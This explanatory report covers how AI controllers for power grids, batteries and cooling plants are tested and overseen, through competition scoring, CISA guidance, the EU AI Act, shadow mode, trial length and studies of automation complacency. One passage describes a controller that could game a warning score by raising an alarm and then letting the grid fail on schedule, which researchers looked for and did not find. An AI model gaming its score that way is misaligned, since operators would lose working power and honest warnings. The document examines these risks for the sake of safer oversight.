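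In the final test, the controller completed 189 of 208 runs and scored 64.39. In the earlier validation round, it completed only 184 but scored 72.93. A controller can complete more runs and still score lower because the score depends on cost, and a blackout early in the week costs more than one near the end. The team hasn't found the cause of this drop.

The team also tried learned components in earlier versions. One that suggested extra actions did not detectably improve results, and another that ranked actions only matched the hand-written formula. A third, which chose actions directly, performed worse after training than before. For this task, a good simulator and a carefully written cost function did at least as well as the learning methods they tested.

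### Warning the operator before failing

Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021) ran a competition, described in *Learning to run a power network with trust*, in which controllers also had to warn a human operator when they were about to fail. The researchers expected people to remain in charge of real grids for the foreseeable future, and a person can take over only if there is time to understand the problem.

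The total score was:

score = 0.7 × operating score + 0.3 × alarm score

A run without a blackout earned the full 100 alarm points. If the grid failed, a useful alarm had to come between 10 and 60 minutes beforehand, ideally at 35 minutes, and name the part of the grid in trouble. A failure without a useful alarm scored −200. The published results for individual runs fit this formula:

alarm score = 100 × (1 − ((minutes of warning − 35) / 25)²) × area factor

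The area factor is 1 for the right area and about 0.67 for the wrong one. (The formula printed in the paper leaves out the square, but the scores match only if it is included.)

To discourage constant alarms, the organisers gave the simulated operator an attention budget. Each alarm uses 1 unit. The budget recovers by 1.5 units a day and never exceeds 3. The controller can't send an alarm when less than 1 unit is left.

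Suppose the budget is full at midnight, the grid fails at 18:00, and four controllers each have an operating score of 40.

| Behaviour | Alarms sent | Alarm score | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | None | −200 | −32 |
| Sends an alarm whenever it can | 00:00, 00:05, 00:10 and 16:15 | −200 | −32 |
| Selective, wrong area | 17:30 | 64 | 47 |
| Selective, right area | 17:30 | 96 | 57 |

The second controller uses up its whole budget in the first 15 minutes and then waits 16 hours for another unit. Its next alarm comes 105 minutes before the blackout, which is too early to count. At this rate, it can send about one alarm every 16 hours, and each is useful only if the grid fails within a particular 50-minute period. If failures happened at random times, it would give a useful warning of about 5% of them.

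The winning controller scored 57.45 overall, with 59.80 for operation and 51.94 for alarms. The runner-up scored 54.69 for operation but only 31.17 for alarms. Both kept the grid running in 16 of the 24 test weeks. The winner gave a useful warning before five of its eight failures, and the runner-up before four. Judging by the scores, only one of those nine warnings named the right area.

The winner searched for a sequence of up to four actions that would relieve an overload and raised an alarm only if it found none. It sent 0.63 alarms a day and had too little budget for an alarm 1.5% of the time, compared with 0.78 and 10% for the runner-up.

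The alarm score rewards predictable failure rather than safe operation. Marot and colleagues tested a simple alarm rule on two controllers, one that did nothing to the grid and an expert system that simulated many possible actions. The improved version of the rule gave successful warnings in 21 of 24 runs for the do-nothing controller and 13 of 24 for the expert system, whose failures were more complicated. If each successful warning earned 60 points and every other run ended in failure without one, the alarm scores would be about 28 for doing nothing and −59 for the expert system. The expert system would then need an operating score above 37 to match doing nothing overall.

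A controller could in principle gain by sending an alarm and then letting the grid fail on schedule. Marot and colleagues looked for this in the failures of the two best entries and found no sign of it. It would be a poor strategy because the objective gives operation a large weight and so penalizes blackouts heavily.

The scoring has two other gaps. A false alarm uses up attention budget but doesn't lower the score, so the scoring does little to discourage unnecessary alarms when the budget is full. The simulated operator also never responds to alarms, so the competition measures whether a warning came at a useful time but not whether a person could have used it to prevent the blackout.

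### Tools that only advise

Several transmission companies have helped researchers write more realistic objectives. *Towards Efficient Multi-Objective Optimisation for Real-World Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) lists goals used by TenneT, which runs the Dutch grid and part of the German one. TenneT wants to control line loads, make few changes to the grid's connections each day, and keep those connections close to normal. Lautenbacher's team, which included staff from TenneT and the German operator 50Hertz, used three rewards that cover similar goals.

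Staff at RTE, 50Hertz and Britain's National Grid ESO co-wrote *RL2Grid* (2025), a benchmark that adds operators' own rules and safety constraints to the simulated grid. The EU-funded AI4REALNET has also supported basic research on switching, including *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025). All of this work uses simulation.

The tools closest to a control room give advice. GridOptions recommends ways to relieve overloaded lines, and operators decide whether to use them. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions as leaving people in full control, and the use of such tools in transmission control rooms as "still in its infancy". *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) connects language models to grid simulation software. The models can run planning studies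 under the human oversight that European law requires, but they don't operate any equipment.

An advisory tool still needs a good objective, because operators can catch a bad suggestion more easily than they can notice a missing one. If GridOptions ranked its suggestions only by the highest line load in the next few minutes, an operator might never see an option with a slightly higher load that keeps a battery charged for the evening.

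### Batteries and the cost of wear

A battery earns money by charging when electricity is cheap and discharging when it is expensive, or by helping to balance supply and demand from second to second. Each cycle also wears it slightly, and the owner pays for that wear when the battery needs replacing years later. Replacement is beyond any practical horizon for the controller, so designers usually estimate the cost of the wear and subtract it from the reward as the wear occurs.

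*A Reinforcement Learning Approach for Optimal Control in Microgrids* (2025) models the charge, temperature and ageing of a 21 kilowatt-hour battery that costs €3,000 to replace. If such a battery lasts for 4,000 full cycles, wear costs about 3.6 cents per kilowatt-hour discharged. Ignoring energy losses, buying a kilowatt-hour at 10 cents and selling it at 12 would then lose 1.6 cents. If the reward left out wear, the same trade would appear to gain 2 cents, and the controller would make it as often as it could.

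Wear also depends on how deeply the battery discharges. *Degradation-Aware Frequency Regulation of a Heterogeneous Battery Fleet via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a controller trained to divide rapid charging and discharging requests among several batteries. In tests on simulated batteries, using a real request signal recorded in 2013, the controller caused far fewer deep cycles and shared the work more evenly.

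Neither study used its controller to run a battery on a live grid. The closest field evidence comes from Lademann and colleagues' test on a factory heating network, which stored heat instead of electricity. As with costs, the controller's energy efficiency was better than that of the fixed rules in simulation but worse over three days on the real network (72.4% compared with 74.7%). A grid battery is easier to model than a heating network, but its wear is harder to check because a three-day trial would be far too short to measure it.

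## How operators check a controller: guidance and practice

Operators usually have to decide whether to trust a controller before its slowest effects have appeared. Battery wear takes years to measure, and heat can stay in a building after the person who approved the setpoint has finished their shift. Until those results arrive, operators have to rely on tests, limits and supervision, and governments have begun to publish advice and rules on all three.

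### What CISA recommends

Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment, including building management systems. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, including the FBI and the British and German cybersecurity authorities, published voluntary guidance on adding AI to these systems. The guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), advises owners to check first whether an established technology would meet their needs. This advice suits plants like the two that Zhao and colleagues simulated without storage, where near-optimal control beat a good rule by at most 1.3%.

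If the AI only makes recommendations, CISA suggests reviewing them like any other proposed change to the plant. If the AI controls equipment, problems can escalate before operators notice, so CISA advises limiting that control unless a person is involved in the decisions. It suggests using safety thresholds, a second sensor or a change in the plant's state to prompt that person to step in. BCOOLER's 47°F setpoint looked safe on one sensor but not on another, which supports using a second sensor.

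With thresholds, the operator does not have to approve every command. A controller that sends a command every five minutes sends 288 a day, and approving them all would take almost five hours at a minute each.

CISA also wants operators to decide in advance when to return control to conventional automation or to a person, for example when the AI's performance falls below a set level. In a slow plant, the choice of measurement matters as much as the level. In the earlier example of shrinking nitrifiers, the blowers could keep ammonia on target for 20 days, so a threshold on ammonia would trip only after no amount of air could keep it there. The oxygen setpoint had doubled by day 9, so a threshold at that level would have left 11 days to rebuild the population.

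CISA holds that humans are ultimately responsible for physical safety. It asks owners to define the roles of everyone involved and to log the AI's actions under a separate identity, so that investigators can distinguish its commands from an operator's. Contracts should let the operator decide when to switch off AI features, and vendors should disclose any sign that their product can give improper advice.

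CISA's examples of roles include data owners, model developers and end users, but no one responsible for the objective. A system's owner could add that role by recording who approved the reward, the horizon and the constraints.

### Whether a setpoint optimiser is a safety component

The European Union's AI Act sets legal requirements for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. These include safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, and in critical digital infrastructure. Recital 55 justifies this classification on the grounds that a failure could endanger life and health on a large scale.

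The duties for these systems apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. For AI in regulated products, they apply from 2 August 2028. Both dates come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards, and most of the standards were still in development at that point.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, defines a safety component as one intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or one whose failure may endanger them. AI meant solely to optimise performance doesn't qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

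A setpoint optimiser therefore usually falls outside the definition of a safety component, but this depends on the plant around it. Suppose a controller lowers the water temperature in a district heating network to save fuel. If independent equipment would catch a dangerous setpoint and restore the heat, the controller is probably not a safety component. If nothing else checks its commands and a mistake could leave a hospital cold in January, the same software probably is one.

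The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) appeared in May, before the amendment became law. According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, the draft applies the infrastructure rules only to organisations that a government has designated as critical entities. That limit alone would exclude most office buildings.

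The draft's examples don't make clear whether setpoint optimisers are high-risk. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page lists AI that adjusts traffic lights as high-risk. It excludes AI that forecasts electricity demand, because other systems handle the core safety functions. Neither example is much like a controller that sets a chemical dose or a water temperature.

Some of the examples are also hard to reconcile. AI that detects anomalies to support decisions about grid stability is high-risk, while AI that detects anomalies in grid data for an operator to check is not. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026.

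Article 14 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can understand their limits, guard against relying on them too much, override them and stop them. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign competent people to oversee it and to keep its logs for at least six months. Six months may be too short for a slow plant. RLCore's comparison of membranes at Drayton Valley took ten months, and someone investigating a decline at the end would need the commands from the beginning.

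According to McCann FitzGerald, high-risk systems already in use by December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those that public authorities use must comply by August 2030. A new reward function can alter a controller's behaviour more than new software around it would, but it isn't clear whether it would count as a significant change.

### Offline and hardware tests

Engineers can approve a controller in stages: offline tests, hardware tests, shadow mode, limited control and then wider control. *LC-Opt* (Naug, Guillen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a roadmap towards deployment for liquid-cooled data centres, but its experiments used a simulated twin of the Frontier supercomputer's cooling system.

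Offline tests can check the objective as well as the software. In LC-Opt, one set of controllers runs the cooling towers and receives a higher reward for using less tower power. Another runs the server cabinets and receives a higher reward for lower temperatures. If the tower controller lets the water warm up, the cabinet controller can compensate by pumping more of it, but neither reward counts the extra electricity the cabinet pumps use. Scoring every test on the whole plant's energy use would expose this.

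Engineers can also use old records to estimate what different settings would have done. In *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center*, Jadhav and Liu (2026) used a year of readings from Frontier to train a model that predicts the power used by cooling and other support equipment. They counted any use above the prediction as excess, which totaled about 85 megawatt-hours, and estimated that slightly warmer water and lower flows could have saved up to 96% of it.

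The excess may not be real. It averages about 10 kilowatts, while the model's average error on test data was 26 kilowatts. The method counts only the times when the plant used more power than predicted, so if the model's errors were as often too high as too low, they would create about 13 kilowatts of apparent excess even in a perfectly run plant.

The replay also leaves out the plant's response. For each ten-minute step, Jadhav and Liu changed the supply temperature and flow but kept the recorded temperature of the returning water and the recent history. Servers producing the same heat would have made the returning water warmer than recorded, and the next step would have started from that higher temperature. The replay can still rule out implausible settings, and Jadhav and Liu log every proposed change for reviewers to check.

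Hardware tests connect the real control equipment to a simulated plant. CISA recommends them after simpler tests have gone well and before any test on the production system. They can reveal commands in the wrong units, messages that arrive late and a fallback that doesn't take over. But real control equipment usually runs in real time, so simulating a week takes a week, and engineers are unlikely to run a test that covers a whole season.

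### What shadow mode cannot show

In shadow mode, the new controller receives live data and logs its decisions while the existing controller runs the plant. This catches crashes, missing sensor readings and commands outside the limits. It also shows how often the two controllers disagree. When they do, it can't show the delayed results of the new controller's decisions, because the plant doesn't carry them out.

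The room with a time constant of 10 hours is at 24°C at 10:00, when the learned controller proposes a cut in cooling that would eventually let it settle at 30°C. The rule-based controller instead holds the room at 24°C. At 14:00 the learned controller again receives a reading of 24°C and proposes the same cut. If the first cut had been made, the room would already have been at 26°C.

In shadow mode, the rule-based controller still runs the building, so every decision the new controller logs starts from conditions that the rule-based controller created. A month of this tests thousands of individual decisions, but not how each would affect the next. This also puts a good controller at a disadvantage. For example, a controller that would pre-cool the building overnight never gets to start the morning with a cold building, so its logged afternoon decisions are not the ones it would make if it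 were in control.

A simulator can estimate what would have followed, but shadow mode can check its predictions only for the old controller's actions.

Limited control is the first stage with real consequences. An operator can restrict the controller to a narrow range of settings, as Google did, or to a few machines, as in Zhan and colleagues' server rooms. Restricting it to office hours is less useful in a slow plant, because staff would be present for the decisions but not for the results, and the night shift would have to deal with any stored heat. It makes more sense to let the controller run overnight within tight limits and to widen them only after the plant has had time to respond. Wider control needs its own tests, because controllers that work well alone can interfere with each other, as they did at Merck.

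### How long a live trial takes

Daily energy use varies with the weather and the number of people in a building, and a trial has to run long enough for the saving to stand out. If days are independent, the number needed for each controller is about:

days = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (daily variation / saving)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, meaning a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real saving of the chosen size. The variation is the standard deviation of daily use. To detect a 10% saving when daily use varies by 15%, each controller needs 2 × 7.84 × 2.25 = 35.3 days, rounded up to 36, so the whole trial takes 72 days.

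| Saving to detect | Daily variation | Days per controller |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 36 |
| 5% | 15% | 142 |
| 10% | 8% | 11 |
| 5% | 8% | 41 |

Detecting a saving half as large takes four times as many days. The last two rows show how much adjusting for weather and load helps if it reduces the unexplained variation from 15% to 8%.

Real days aren't independent, because hot days tend to follow hot days. Suppose each controller runs for one unbroken period, and the correlation in energy use is 0.5 between one day and the next and halves with each additional day between them. Each controller then needs (1 + 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 3 times as many days, or about 106.

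Alternating the controllers daily avoids most of this problem, since neighbouring days have similar weather, but it lets heat carry over from one controller to the next. Longer turns are a compromise. If each turn lasts four days and the first day is discarded, getting 36 usable days per controller takes 48 days each, or 96 in total. Any remaining correlation can lengthen the trial further. BCOOLER's three-month trials gave each controller about 45 days, which is reasonable for savings of around 10% but too few for 3%.

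A trial long enough to measure energy use is still short for judging safety. As with Zhan and colleagues' 2,000 hours, 36 days without a fault rules out only frequent faults, here those that occur more than about once every 12 days. It also provides no evidence about membrane wear or seasonal changes in the bacterial population.

### How well people supervise automation

CISA warns that operators who rely on AI may overlook problems that the AI misses, and may lose the skills to run the plant by hand. The guidance cites no experiments, but psychologists have studied both risks for decades, mostly with flight simulators.

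In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh asked people to steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automated system monitored the engines. People caught about a third of the faults the system missed when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when its reliability alternated between high and low. People whose only task was watching the engines did much better than those with other tasks, but few control rooms can spare someone to do only that.

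Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found in 1999 that students using an automated aid missed about 41% of the events it failed to report, while students without the aid missed about 3%. When the aid gave advice that the other instruments contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments by Linda Onnasch and colleagues found that more automation generally improved performance when the automation worked and worsened performance when it failed. The losses were most likely when automation went from analysing information to choosing actions, as it does when a setpoint controller replaces a forecasting tool.

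Some skills fade faster than others. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots with much of the automation switched off. The pilots could still fly by hand fairly well, but many had trouble keeping track of their position and deciding what to do next. A plant operator might likewise remember how to start a chiller but not how to judge when a second one is worth starting.

Students and pilots are imperfect stand-ins for plant operators, and supervision is probably harder in a plant because it responds more slowly. A pilot feels a wrong turn within seconds. In the 10-hour room, the controller makes 120 more decisions before one decision has had 63% of its effect. An operator who sees no alarms during that time can come to trust the controller before there is any real evidence of how well it works.

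Returning the plant to the rules for a day or two each month would keep the operators in practice, test the fallback, and provide fresh data for comparing the controllers. The plant would lose the energy saving on those days.

### What to show when results take hours

Better displays help operators, particularly with unplanned events. In 2008, Catherine Burns and colleagues tested three sets of displays with licensed nuclear operators in a plant simulator. Operators better understood situations their procedures didn't cover when they used the set that showed physical relationships in the plant, such as mass and energy balances. The displays made little difference in situations covered by the procedures.

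An operator cannot judge a command to a slow plant from current readings alone. The operator also needs the predicted trajectory, which is the path each important reading should follow if the controller is right. The table shows a display for the 10-hour room, with an upper limit of 26°C and invented power figures. Both predictions assume the settings stay the same.

| | Learned controller's choice | Rule-based controller's choice |
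|---|---|---|
| Cooling power now | 60 kW | 80 kW |
| Room now | 24.0°C | 24.0°C |
| Predicted in 1 hour | 24.4°C | 24.0°C |
| Predicted in 4 hours | 25.3°C | 24.2°C |
| Predicted in 8 hours | 26.2°C | 24.3°C |

From the first three rows alone, the learned controller seems to save 20 kilowatts while raising the temperature by less than half a degree. The last row shows that it will have to change its settings within about seven hours to stay below the limit, so the operator can ask whether the chillers will have the capacity. Showing the rule-based choice alongside also gives operators a sense of scale, since most know roughly how the plant behaves under the rules.

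The display should mark which limits are currently restricting a setting. Otherwise, an operator who sees a water temperature setting of 8°C can't tell whether the controller chose it or the safety filter lowered it from 11°C.

Each prediction also needs a set time for someone to check it. The person who approves a command at 14:00 may be at home by 22:00, when the room was predicted to reach 26.2°C. If the log shows the prediction beside the new reading, the next shift can judge whether to trust the controller's forecasts.

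Naug and colleagues train a language model to imitate the learned controller and explain its actions, and they also convert the controller into decision trees. The trees are easier to verify, because an engineer can follow each branch and compare its output with the original controller's. A language model can give a sensible explanation for a setpoint that doesn't match how the original controller computed it. CISA considers it an open question whether explanation tools are good enough for operational technology, and advises that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions there.

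### Tools that only read and advise

Some new products leave all control to people. In October 2026, Phaidra announced that the operator Aligned Data Centers would use Phaidra's Prism software across its sites. Salivio (2026) reports in *Phaidra partners Aligned on AI data centre operations* that Prism has read-only access to operating documents and to data from the building management and power monitoring systems. It looks for early signs of trouble, helps staff trace the cause and answers questions in ordinary language.

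Google's operators had found recommendations too laborious to carry out. Setpoint advice every five minutes is tiresome to follow, but Prism warns operators about problems such as a failing pump, which is useful even if a warning comes only once a month.

Prism has read-only access, so it can't send a bad command to a chiller. An operator can still send one by following poor advice from Prism, and the experiments on automated aids suggest that people often follow such advice. The announcement includes no figures for how many faults Prism finds or how often it is wrong.

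False-alarm rates matter because real faults are rare. CISA advises operators to compare a system's false alarms with the number of real faults. Suppose a tool checks the plant every hour, and a fault is present in one check out of 1,000. The tool detects 90% of faults but raises a false alarm in 1% of the other checks. Over 1,000 hours, it will average about ten false alarms and 0.9 correct alarms, so only about one alarm in 12 is correct. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would make nearly half of the alarms correct.
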